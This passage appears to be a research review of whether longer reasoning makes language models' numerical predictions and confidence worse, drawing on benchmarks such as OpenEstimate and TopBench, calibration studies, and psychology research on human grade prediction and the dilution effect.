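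Several other studies vary how much a model reasons on tasks closer to predicting student grades. They measure either the error of the model's estimates or the quality of its confidence in them, so they can show whether longer reasoning tends to make uncertain estimates worse. They don't directly test whether longer reasoning moves predictions towards weakly predictive features, because none of them measures how much weight the model gives each feature.

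### Error when a model estimates an average

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) had language models estimate 178 statistics, mostly averages for particular groups. The researchers calculated 43 of the true values from Glassdoor job listings, 61 from PitchBook, a database of companies and investments, and 74 from NHANES, a US health survey. For example, a model might have to estimate the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level.

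The average weight of all American adults is easy to find, but probably nobody has published the average for that combination of conditions. A model has to start from a general average and adjust it for each condition, much as it adjusts a typical grade for each habit. The answer is less noisy than a single student's grade, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average.

Each model answered with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve centred on 92 kilograms with a standard deviation of 4. Renda and colleagues measured how far the centre of the distribution was from the true value, and compared that error with the error of an estimate based on five random records from the same group. With medium reasoning effort, OpenAI's o4-mini had the smaller error on 37 percent of the Glassdoor questions, 51 percent of the PitchBook questions and 74 percent of the NHANES questions.

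They then varied o4-mini's reasoning effort and reported no consequential effect on its performance. Changing the system prompt or how the model expressed its distribution also made no real difference.

This result counts against a general rule that longer reasoning harms estimates, but o4-mini was unlikely to show this harm. On the student grades, its errors showed no consistent trend even without examples. o3-mini would have been a more informative test because its grade predictions got worse in every setup, but Renda and colleagues ran it only at medium effort.

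The prompt may also have narrowed the difference between effort levels. Its standard version calls for detailed reasoning before the distribution, so o4-mini probably wrote out an analysis in its visible answer even at low effort. The comparison is therefore between some reasoning and more, whereas most of the change in Claude Opus 4's grade predictions occurred between no reasoning and a little.

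The choice of questions also matters, because the researchers kept a group only if its average differed from the overall average by at least 5 percent. That makes sense for a test of knowledge, since a model could otherwise do well by repeating the overall average. But it removes the cases where the best adjustment is close to zero, such as sleep in the student table, and a model that adjusts for everything would do badly on those.

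The existing answers could still provide a partial test. Of the 178 questions, 19 have no conditions, 53 have one, 60 have two and 46 have three. If longer reasoning made each adjustment too large, going from low to high effort should increase errors most on the questions with three conditions and hardly at all on those with none.

Renda and colleagues chose these averages partly because of a problem with forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. Once the event has happened, its outcome enters the text used to train new models, so a later model may recall the result instead of predicting it. This would complicate any comparison of short and long reasoning on past events, because longer reasoning might improve a model's recall without making it a better forecaster. Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions that resolve after they collect the predictions.

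### Error when a model predicts from a table

*TopBench* (Ji, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that require a prediction from a table of past cases. Its 779 questions draw on 35 Kaggle tables about everyday matters (13), finance (12) and healthcare (10). In one question, a 51-year-old man from the southwestern United States describes himself and asks how large a medical insurance bill to expect. The table lists other people's age, sex, body mass index, number of children, smoking status, region and bill, but has no row for him.

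The researchers ran separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. In one setting, the model received the table as text and could respond only in text. In the other, it could also write and run Python code. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The first column of scores is for predicting a single outcome, the second for choosing between two or more cases, and the third for predicting whether a change, such as moving to another region, would raise or lower the outcome.

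| Model | Single outcome | Choice between cases | Direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Instruct, text only | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, text only | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 Instruct, text only | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, text only | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Instruct, with code | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking, with code | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
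| Qwen3 Instruct, with code | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 Thinking, with code | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

Thinking made little difference to DeepSeek-V3.2 when it had only text. The changes of 0.02 and 0.04 are about as large as chance would produce, since a score of 0.57 on the 186 choice questions has a standard error of 0.036. The scores are also unstable between two sets of results in the same paper. Both shorten overlong tables by the same rule, but the Thinking version scores 0.61 on the choice questions in one and 0.51 in the other.

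The Thinking version of Qwen3 did much worse than the Instruct version with text alone, but much better on two of the three tasks with code. Alibaba trained the two versions separately, so they differ in more than the amount of reasoning.

Ji and colleagues trace much of Qwen3 Thinking's poor performance to a failure they call the "Exhaustive Retrieval Loop". The model reasons as if the person in the question must already be in the table, and checks the rows one by one until it runs out of room or reports a match that doesn't exist. The researchers report that more than half of the model's text-only cases ended in repetitive loops.

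Some of these cases must still have produced a usable answer. If half of the single-outcome questions had scored zero, the other half would have needed to average 0.88 for the overall average to reach 0.44. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model in the text-only setting, averaged only 0.65.

Longer reasoning does harm in such a loop, but for a different reason than with the student grades. Opus 4 predicted a grade but apparently adjusted it too much, whereas Qwen3 Thinking never started predicting. A clearer prompt might fix this without changing how the model weights features. The Instruct version had also often looked for an existing record, using code. When Ji and colleagues told it which column to predict and what the columns meant, its score for single outcomes with code rose from 0.43 to 0.56.

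Longer reasoning can also lower a score through formatting errors. Another task requires a model to save a file with a filtered or ranked list of cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking produced an unreadable file for 36 of the 214 questions, compared with one for the Instruct version. It also scored lower on this task, but part of that gap is due to the unreadable files rather than worse predictions.

The scoring is too coarse to show a change as small as the one in the student grades. For a numerical outcome, 60 percent of the score depends on the point estimate's error divided by the full range of outcomes in the data. The other 40 percent depends on how well the model's stated range overlaps with a band around the real value. Suppose grades run from 5 to 10 and longer reasoning increases the average error by 0.2 points. The point-estimate part of the score then falls by 0.6 × 0.2 / 5, or 0.024.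 Only 116 of the 274 single-outcome questions ask for a number, so even if all 116 got worse by this much, the average score over all 274 would fall by only about 0.01.

TopBench therefore shows that thinking doesn't cause a collapse in DeepSeek-V3.2's predictions but can cause one in Qwen3's. It can't rule out a harmful effect of the size that Gema and colleagues found. Because the table contains past cases with their outcomes, the closest comparison is with Gema and colleagues' few-shot condition, where reasoning length made little difference to most models.

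A better method can still give a worse answer in a single case, as the insurance question shows. The man, a non-smoker with a BMI of 39.7, had a bill of $9,391. Working from text, DeepSeek-V3.2 Instruct predicted $9,630 to $10,000, which Ji and colleagues attribute to similar rows in the table. With code, it fitted a formula and predicted $13,500 to $14,000. Across the benchmark, though, models did better on average when they fitted a predictor. A combination of standard statistical methods did better still, scoring 0.76 on single outcomes when the researchers supplied the features and the target, compared with 0.66 for Gemini 3 Flash with code.

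### Error when a model guesses the experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the reasoning budget in much finer steps, from 0 to 24,576 tokens. They used 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where many findings are labeled as having low, medium, high or very high confidence. The researchers removed the labels and asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict them.

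Although the title refers to calibration, the model estimates how confident the experts were, not how confident it is in its own answer, so the study belongs with those on error. The researchers also convert the four labels to the numbers 0 to 3 and compare the average prediction with the average real label, which gives the difference of means in the formula for squared error. By overconfidence, they mean that the predictions are too high on average.

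Without reasoning, the model's predictions overstated the experts' confidence by 6 percent. At a budget of 384 tokens, they overstated it by 21.3 percent. The share of exactly correct labels followed a less regular path:

| Reasoning budget | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 41.7% |
| Best budget, between 64 and 192 | 45.0% |
| 768 | 35.7% |
| 24,576 | 41.7% |

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that larger budgets consistently impair calibration. Their accuracy figures don't support "consistently", because the model does slightly better with a small budget than with none, and as well with the largest budget as with none. With 300 statements, each percentage has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the gain with a small budget could be chance. The fall from 45.0 to 35.7 percent is harder to attribute to chance, but comparing the highest and lowest of many results exaggerates the difference.

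A second dataset shows a pattern closer to Opus 4's. The International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified 1,053 substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted 66.9 percent of the classifications correctly without reasoning, 62.4 percent once it began to reason, and 62.2 percent at the largest budget. Almost all the loss came when it began to reason, as with the correlations for the student grades. The overstatement also rose, from 15.6 percent without reasoning to 35.6 percent at 320 tokens.

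These results are some evidence that longer reasoning can shift the level of a model's estimates. The shift was upwards for IPCC statements and downwards for the student who exercises nine hours a day. A plausible explanation for both is that longer reasoning may produce more reasons why a scientific claim is true, or why a student with odd habits would get worse grades. But Lacombe and colleagues did not analyze the traces for this, and the statements have no separate features whose weights they could have compared.

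When the model could search the web, its accuracy rose to 88.3 percent. The researchers take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. That may be true, but the IPCC prints the confidence label directly after each statement in its public reports, so a search could have found the label itself rather than evidence for it.

### Confidence in the model's own answer

A model can make a poor estimate and still be right about how uncertain it is. If Opus 4 had predicted a grade of 5 and added that anything from 3 to 8 was possible, a user would have known not to rely on the 5. Gema and colleagues collected only the predicted grades, so their data can't show whether longer reasoning also made the models misjudge their own accuracy.

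On factual questions, reasoning seems to make models' stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than non-reasoning models, and that their calibration improves as the reasoning trace gets longer. Qwen3 was significantly better calibrated with thinking mode on than off, which is a cleaner comparison than one between different models. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when given three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to imitate, on both datasets and all three measures in the experiment.

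Perhaps this happens because a model that is unsure of a fact tends to produce several candidate answers as it reasons, and can then take its own hesitation into account. Uncertainty about a grade comes instead from what the record leaves out, and a model could write a fluent, consistent analysis of the record without ever encountering that uncertainty. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* is good evidence that longer reasoning doesn't always make models overconfident, but it may not carry over to predictions about people.

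Renda and colleagues measured something closer to this, because their models had to give a full distribution for each statistic. The researchers scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares a distribution with the real value; lower scores are better. If a model names a single number with complete certainty, the score equals the absolute error.

Suppose the real average weight is 90 kilograms and a model's best estimate is 85. If its prediction is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, the score is 3.0, where lower is better. The score worsens to 4.4 with a standard deviation of 1, which is overconfident, and to 5.2 with a standard deviation of 20, which is underconfident. The model does best when its stated uncertainty matches the size of its error, but a more accurate estimate would also improve the score, so the score reflects both accuracy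 and calibration.

Reasoning models did somewhat better on this score. Relative to the five-record estimates, o4-mini scored 1.17 on the health questions, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 1.86. Their scores were 2.42 and 3.31 on the Glassdoor questions and 1.01 and 1.10 on the PitchBook questions. But these models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and changing o4-mini's reasoning effort made no meaningful difference here either.

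### When the measure of confidence decides the result

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found that reasoning can make one measure of confidence much less useful and another more useful. They tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They mostly compared the same model with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

One of their confidence measures is the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its final answer. Another, agreement, is the share of ten answers to the same question that match the most common one. The researchers mainly examined whether these measures rank correct answers above incorrect ones, which would let a user discard the least trustworthy answers. Their ranking score is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one.

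A model could rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated if it is too confident in all of them.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. In each cell, the first number is without step-by-step reasoning and the second is with it.

| Test | Correct answers | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of cats and dogs | 79.3%, 76.2% | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.26 |
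| General knowledge about images | 55.9%, 52.1% | 0.53, 0.24 | 0.44, 0.48 |
| University-level questions | 38.1%, 46.0% | 0.45, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.43 |
| Mathematics with images | 63.6%, 70.4% | 0.43, 0.22 | 0.35, 0.68 |

Ranking by answer probability got worse on all four tests, even where reasoning improved the answers. Ranking by agreement improved on three tests and got worse on the one with cats and dogs, where there is little to reason about. Results were mixed when the model judged whether its own answer was correct.

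Welch and colleagues attribute the decline in answer probability to what the trace already contains. Once a model has written that an object is three inches long, the answer "3" is almost certain to follow, even if it is wrong. The probability then mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the preceding text.

To test this, the researchers took the general knowledge questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, masked every mention of it, and recalculated the probabilities. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Length itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because confidence was lower on average when traces were longer.

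A reasoning trace about a student can commit the model to an answer in the same way. With the largest reasoning budget, Opus 4 wrote that the grade would be between 4 and 5, then answered 5. After it had written that range, a high probability for "5" would not have been a reason to trust the answer.

For numerical estimates, the spread of repeated predictions shows how well they agree. If ten predictions for one student range from 5 to 8, a user can see that the model's answer depends heavily on chance. But the spread doesn't reveal errors that the model makes every time. If a model subtracts two points for nine hours of exercise in every trace, its ten predictions will be similar but all too low. The results for Opus 4 suggest this kind of problem, since random variation can't explain its shift towards sleep.

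### Why the weights remain untested

Of these studies, *TopBench* comes closest to offering evidence on how models weight features. It reports that models without code, when choosing between two cases, often looked for similar rows and justified their choice with a feature that was noticeable but not causal. The paper gives an example but doesn't measure how often this happened, or whether it happened more in long traces than in short ones.

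Their saved answers couldn't settle the matter either, because the 274 single-outcome questions are spread over 35 tables, or about eight predictions per table. With eight predictions, a true correlation of 0.2 between a feature and the predictions could easily be measured as 0.7 by chance. Gema and colleagues had 500 students from the same table, so they could detect a change in the weights.

A real test would collect predictions for several hundred test cases from one table, with every case run at each reasoning budget. The table should include some features that sound relevant but predict little. The insurance data might have such features, since the number of children and the region may add much less to a prediction than smoking does. Among the nine people whose rows Ji and colleagues print with the example, the four smokers have bills between about $27,000 and $59,000, and the five non-smokers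 have bills between about $1,300 and $23,000. If a model gave less weight to smoking and more to the number of children as it reasoned for longer, that would replicate the finding on a new subject. As with the student grades, researchers would first have to find out where the records came from.

### Reading off the prediction partway through a trace

All of these comparisons look only at the answer a model gives when it has finished. A method from research on a different problem could show when in the trace a prediction changes. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, study models that reach a correct answer and then reason their way to a wrong one, which Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, also associate with longer reasoning. To find the point where the correct answer first appears, Caldarella and colleagues follow these steps:

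1. They let the model write a complete reasoning trace and split it into steps at the line breaks.
2. They cut the trace after each step, and also make a version with no reasoning at all.
3. To each shortened trace they add the same ending, which begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and leads straight into a final answer.
4. The model completes the answer, and a second, smaller model extracts it so that the researchers can compare it with the correct one.

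They tested this on questions with exact answers, such as mathematics problems. Researchers could do the same with grades, using an ending such as "My prediction for this student's grade is". For student 471, they could get a prediction before any reasoning, after the passage on his sleep, after the passage on his exercise, and after the story about exhaustion. The table uses invented numbers to show two patterns that might emerge.

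| Text the model has when it predicts | The story lowers the grade | The instruction lowers the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Also the passages on study and sleep | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| Also the passage on exercise | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| Also the story about exhaustion | 5.0 | 5.0 |

In the first pattern, the prediction falls as the model writes, so the text probably contributes to the error. In the second, the prediction is low before the model writes anything, so the text would only justify a grade the model already favoured. The prompt stays the same at every cut, so the method separates the effect of the text from the effect of the requested budget.

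Researchers could calculate the correlation between each feature and the predictions at every cut, across all 500 students. They could also fit a formula for the predictions using the four activities other than exercise. If the weight of sleep rose from 0.1 points per hour before the reasoning to 0.4 at the end, and the weight of study hours fell, that would be direct evidence of a shift during the trace. Ten cuts per student, with five predictions at each, would require 25,000 predictions, but each is only a few tokens long.

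Traces about different students cover the features in different orders, so researchers could group the cuts by content. For example, they could compare the predictions just before and just after each passage on sleep. Among students who sleep less than seven hours, the average drop would show how many points the model subtracts for short sleep. The right adjustment in the student table is close to zero.

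Caldarella and colleagues treat the first cut at which the answer is correct as the best place to stop. This part of their method doesn't carry over to predicted grades, because few are exactly right. Picking the most accurate prediction in each trace instead would make almost any trace seem to contain a good prediction that the model later abandoned. If ten predictions for a student are independent guesses with an average error of 0.6 points, the best of them will be off by only about 0.09 points on average, by luck alone. A fair analysis would fix the stopping point in advance, such as after a quarter of the trace, and average the errors of all students there.

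The added ending could also influence the prediction. A model that has to answer abruptly might choose a safe number such as 7, and a model interrupted in the middle of a passage on sleep might give sleep too much weight. Researchers could check for the first problem by adding the ending to the complete trace and comparing the resulting grade with the one the model gave on its own. Repeating the analysis with two or three different endings would show how much the wording matters.

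Access to the models is a harder limit. The method requires making a model continue from a truncated reasoning trace, which anyone can do with public weights. But on the student grades, R1 was the only model with public weights that got worse with longer reasoning, and only over part of the range. The most practical first step may be to run Grades Regression on newer models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and examine the traces of any that get worse.

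## Do people also predict worse when they think longer or know more?

Some psychology experiments in which people predict students' grades show how much weight people give to weak information, which the studies of language models above do not. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave three groups the same ten scores and asked each group to predict the grade point averages (GPAs) of ten imaginary students. The scores were percentiles, so a score of 65 meant that the student had done better than 65 percent of the class.

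The groups differed only in what they believed the scores measured. The first group believed the scores measured grades, so its members only had to convert one scale into another. The second believed the scores came from a test of mental concentration, on which the same person could do well one day and badly the next. The third believed the scores measured sense of humor, and the researchers warned this group that humor doesn't predict grades accurately.

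| What the scores measured | People | Average predicted GPA | Standard deviation of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grades | 32 | 2.27 | 0.91 |
| Mental concentration | 37 | 2.35 | 0.87 |
| Sense of humor | 35 | 2.46 | 0.69 |

Predictions should lie closer together when they are based on weaker information. The second group hardly moderated its predictions. The third group did, but Kahneman and Tversky calculate that its predictions would be appropriate only if humor and grades correlated at about 0.7. If the correlation is really 0.2 and grades have a standard deviation of 0.91, the formula for squared error gives the third group's predictions an RMSE of about 1.03, compared with 0.91 for predicting the average grade for everyone.

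In another of their experiments, worthless information displaced a useful prior. People read that a man came from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the probability that he was an engineer. With no description of him, they answered 30 percent if the group had 30 engineers and 70 percent if it had 70. One of the descriptions they read was of Dick, a capable, motivated 30-year-old whose colleagues like him. It gave no clue to his profession, yet the median answer was 50 percent whether the group had 30 engineers or 70.

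Chan and Feldman have planned an online replication of seven of the paper's studies, including the one on grades (*The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, Peer Community in Registered Reports, 2024).

### Interviews that made predictions worse

The students in that experiment were imaginary, so nobody could check the predictions. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) used real students. In its first study, 76 undergraduates each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's GPA for one semester. They also knew the student's courses and previous GPA, and the researchers told them that previous GPA was the best single predictor. Most then predicted the GPA of a second student, whom they had not interviewed.

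Predictions made after an interview correlated at 0.31 with the real GPAs, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. Previous GPA alone correlated at 0.65, so the interviewers would have predicted better by simply using each student's previous GPA.

In some of the interviews, after a break halfway through, the student secretly answered yes if the first letters of the question's last two words came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, "Do you enjoy your classes?" would get a no, because Y and C come from different halves. The interviewers who received these answers predicted no worse than the others, and they rated the information they had received just as highly.

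An important weakness of the study is that its many interviewers predicted only seven semester GPAs, from five students. With seven pairs of grades, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95 percent interval from about −0.2 to 0.94, so the usefulness of previous GPA depended heavily on which students happened to take part.

In a second study, 64 people watched recorded interviews with eight other students. This time, previous GPA had a correlation of only 0.37 with the real GPAs. The interviews did not make predictions less accurate. Predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with the real GPAs when people saw an interview and 0.26 when they did not. When Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, interviews still reduced accuracy, but much of that effect came from the first study.

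People don't expect interviews to make their predictions worse. In a third study, 57 percent of 169 students ranked an interview with random answers above no interview for making accurate predictions.

### The dilution effect

Dana and colleagues partly attribute the harm to the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens people's use of relevant information. In a study by Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981), people predicted a low GPA for a student who studied 3 hours a week and a high one for a student who studied 31. When they also learned an irrelevant fact, such as how many plants the student kept, they predicted grades closer to the average.

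Nisbett and his co-authors thought that people predict by resemblance. A student who hardly studies closely resembles the usual picture of someone with poor grades. Adding that the student plays tennis and keeps plants weakens the resemblance, because the picture includes neither.

In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) tested whether people would resist such details if they had to think harder. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the GPA of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Half expected to explain their judgments in a recorded interview afterwards, and the other half believed their answers were anonymous. Everyone had five minutes to write down their thoughts before predicting.

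Some participants also learned irrelevant facts, such as that Robert was cheerful or had never dated anyone for more than two months. At least 80 percent of the people in a pretest had judged each of these facts useless for predicting grades. Other participants learned relevant facts that either supported or contradicted what the study hours suggested. The table shows how far the average prediction was from 3.0, roughly the average GPA at the university.

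| What participants knew | Anonymous | Expecting to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Study hours only | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Study hours and irrelevant facts | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Study hours and supporting facts | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Study hours and contradicting facts | 0.18 | 0.08 |

When people expected to have to explain their predictions, irrelevant facts almost cancelled the influence of study hours on those predictions. These people used more of the information, whether or not it was useful. Caution alone doesn't explain this, because they also made the most extreme predictions when the extra facts supported them.

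In their notes, one participant took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would lower his grades. Another decided that a cheerful person must be superficial, and a third that someone who plays tennis has plenty of energy for studying. Opus 4's story about student 471's exhaustion is very similar. Among the participants who received irrelevant facts, those with more complex notes tended to make more moderate predictions, with a correlation of −0.46 between complexity and distance from the average.

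### Is dilution real, and is it a mistake?

The basic dilution effect may not be reliable for grade predictions. In *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison between relevant facts alone and relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones. Their preregistered study had 796 participants, about twenty times as many as Tetlock and Boettger had for the same comparison among anonymous participants, and found no dilution. This counts strongly against the idea that irrelevant details generally weaken grade predictions. It leaves open whether people who must justify themselves are more vulnerable, but the evidence for that comes from groups of 20.

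The type of irrelevant detail may explain some of the conflicting results. Peters and Rothbart argue in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* that a detail matters if it changes how well the person fits a category. A detail about plants doesn't fit the picture of a lazy student, so it weakens that picture. An irrelevant detail that does fit, such as a messy room, might strengthen the picture and make the prediction more extreme.

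Dilution doesn't necessarily make predictions less accurate. Robert is fictional, so Tetlock and Boettger could measure only how extreme the predictions were. If students who study 31 hours a week average 3.3, the anonymous participants' diluted prediction of about 3.3 is better than the 3.6 they gave from study hours alone. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* reports an experiment with simple visual stimuli, where the strength of the evidence was known. People overestimated the useful evidence when they saw it alone but judged mixtures of useful and useless evidence accurately, so the useless evidence corrected their overreaction.

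People may also have a good reason to use irrelevant facts. In conversation, speakers usually mention things because they matter, so a participant may assume that a researcher does the same. Tetlock and Boettger raise this possibility themselves. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* develops the argument and reports an experiment in which useless information also diluted people's judgments of a product.

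This can't be the whole explanation for Robert, because Tetlock and Boettger told participants that the information might not be useful and that they should predict 3.0 if it wasn't. Similarly, adding a sentence such as "some features may be irrelevant" to a model's prompt may not fix its predictions.

A language model may well make the same assumption about relevance. Researchers could test this by telling the model that a database exported every column automatically. If its predictions then depended less on sleep, the assumption would be part of the problem.

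### More information or more thought

An interview or a list of hobbies gives people more information, whereas in Grades Regression the record stays the same and only the instruction to reason changes. The closest human parallel is therefore Tetlock and Boettger's comparison of two groups who read the same facts under different pressure to think about them. An order to use every thinking token might affect a model much as the prospect of being interviewed affects a person.

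Wilson and Schooler (1991) also kept the information the same. People who were asked to analyze their reasons before rating several strawberry jams agreed less with experts' ratings than people who weren't asked to. But rating jam is a matter of taste, so no later outcome can show who was right.

The direction of the error also differs. Dilution pulls predictions towards the average, but Opus 4's prediction for student 471 moved far below it. That looks more like the overreaction that Kahneman and Tversky found, in which people make extreme predictions from a weak cue. Either could be happening across all 500 students, because relying less on study hours and more on sleep could move predictions closer together or further apart.

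The saved predictions could show whether the model is diluting or overreacting to weak features. If their standard deviation falls as the budget grows, the model is diluting. If it rises while the correlation with the real grades falls, the model is overreacting. Pulling the predictions back towards the average grade could help with overreaction, but it would remove even more of the useful variation from diluted predictions.

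### Do tasks that trip up people also trip up models?

Liu and colleagues tested the comparison directly in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They looked through psychological research for tasks on which people do worse when they put their thinking into words, then gave such tasks to models with and without step-by-step reasoning. According to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models (2025)*, reasoning made models worse at three kinds of task:

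- deciding whether a string of letters follows the hidden rules behind earlier examples
- recognizing a face among others with similar descriptions
- learning labels for a set of items when some are exceptions to the pattern

So research on people can help to find tasks where reasoning harms models. But all three tasks involve patterns that are hard to describe, whereas the rule that best predicts grades in the student table is easy to state: students who study more get better grades. The letter task also requires learning from examples, and the models did worst on student grades when they had no examples.

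Thinking longer can also help both people and models, especially on problems designed to mislead people who answer quickly. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models (2022)* reports that step-by-step reasoning helped models avoid such mistakes, although the ChatGPT models solved most of the problems even when told to give only the shortest possible answer. A model can catch such a mistake by checking its arithmetic, but it has no similar way to check how much weight a student's sleep should get in a prediction.

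*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models (2026)* starts from the same psychological research. If tests of implicit bias depend on the kind of statistical learning that verbal reasoning disrupts, reasoning might change models' results on those tests too. As the title indicates, reasoning reduced the measured bias in some cases. Moving away from a first association can therefore help, though when Opus 4 predicted grades, its first association, between study and good grades, happened to be the useful one.

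*Trust, but Don't Verify (2026)* is closer to the question of weak cues. It measures how much a source influences a model's answer, comparing sources that describe a plausible method with sources that give minimal detail. The table shows how much a plausible method increased a source's influence when the same model answered with thinking off and on.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
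| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Specious numbers increased a source's influence almost as much as a plausible method, which can be a good reason to trust a source. The models had this problem with thinking off, and thinking did not correct it in any of them. Only Qwen3 changed substantially with thinking on, mainly because it trusted the minimal sources less. By contrast, thinking considerably changed Opus 4's weights when it predicted student grades. The newer Claude models may be more stable, or judging sources may be a different problem from predicting grades.

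These experiments don't show that people and models go wrong for the same reason. A person who expects an interview may worry about looking careless, and there is no evidence that anything similar happens in a model. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology (2025)* gives a reason for doubt. It tested R1, one of the nine models in Grades Regression, on sentences that people find hard to understand, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb. R1 wrote longer traces for these sentences than for ordinary ones, which resembles how people respond. But people read ordinary sentences without effort, while R1's traces for them were often around 1,000 tokens and many ran to about 3,000.

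### Why simple rules often win

If thinking carefully about each case can make predictions worse, it may be better to choose a weight for each feature once and use the same weights for every case. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes reviewed situations in which even formulas with random weights beat human judges, as long as each weight had the right sign. These formulas also beat formulas fitted to the judges' own predictions.

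Equal weights can predict almost as well as the best possible weights. Suppose two uncorrelated features, measured on the same scale, have correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 with the outcome. With the best weights, predictions have a correlation of √(0.5² + 0.3²), or 0.58, with the outcome. With equal weights, the correlation is (0.5 + 0.3) / √2, or 0.57.

A judge may use the best weights on average but depart from them in individual cases because one person's story seems more convincing than another's. If these departures are random and their standard deviation is half that of the best-weighted predictions, the correlation falls from 0.58 to 0.58 / √1.25, or 0.52. The judge knows more than the crude formula but predicts worse, because the formula applies the same weights to every case.

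People can learn to use information better. Neumann et al. (2021) found that an educational intervention made people's predictions more accurate, but only temporarily.

With a language model, a user can enforce the rule. The model could state its weights once, as in *AutoElicit*, and a program could apply them to all 500 students. A story about one student's exhaustion then couldn't change his predicted grade. Longer reasoning might still lead the model to state worse weights, but a person could inspect them before using them.

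A fixed rule also needs the right features and the right directions, and it can fail badly without them. Common sense suggests that study and sleep raise grades and that stress lowers them. In the student table, the correlations with grades are 0.73 for study, −0.10 for sleep and 0.58 for stress. If a rule weighted the three equally in the common-sense directions, these would combine to 0.73 − 0.10 − 0.58 = 0.05, so its predictions would have almost no relationship with the grades. A few known grades would usually be enough to correct the mistake about stress. In a random sample of 16 students, the correlation between stress and grades would be negative only about one time in a hundred.
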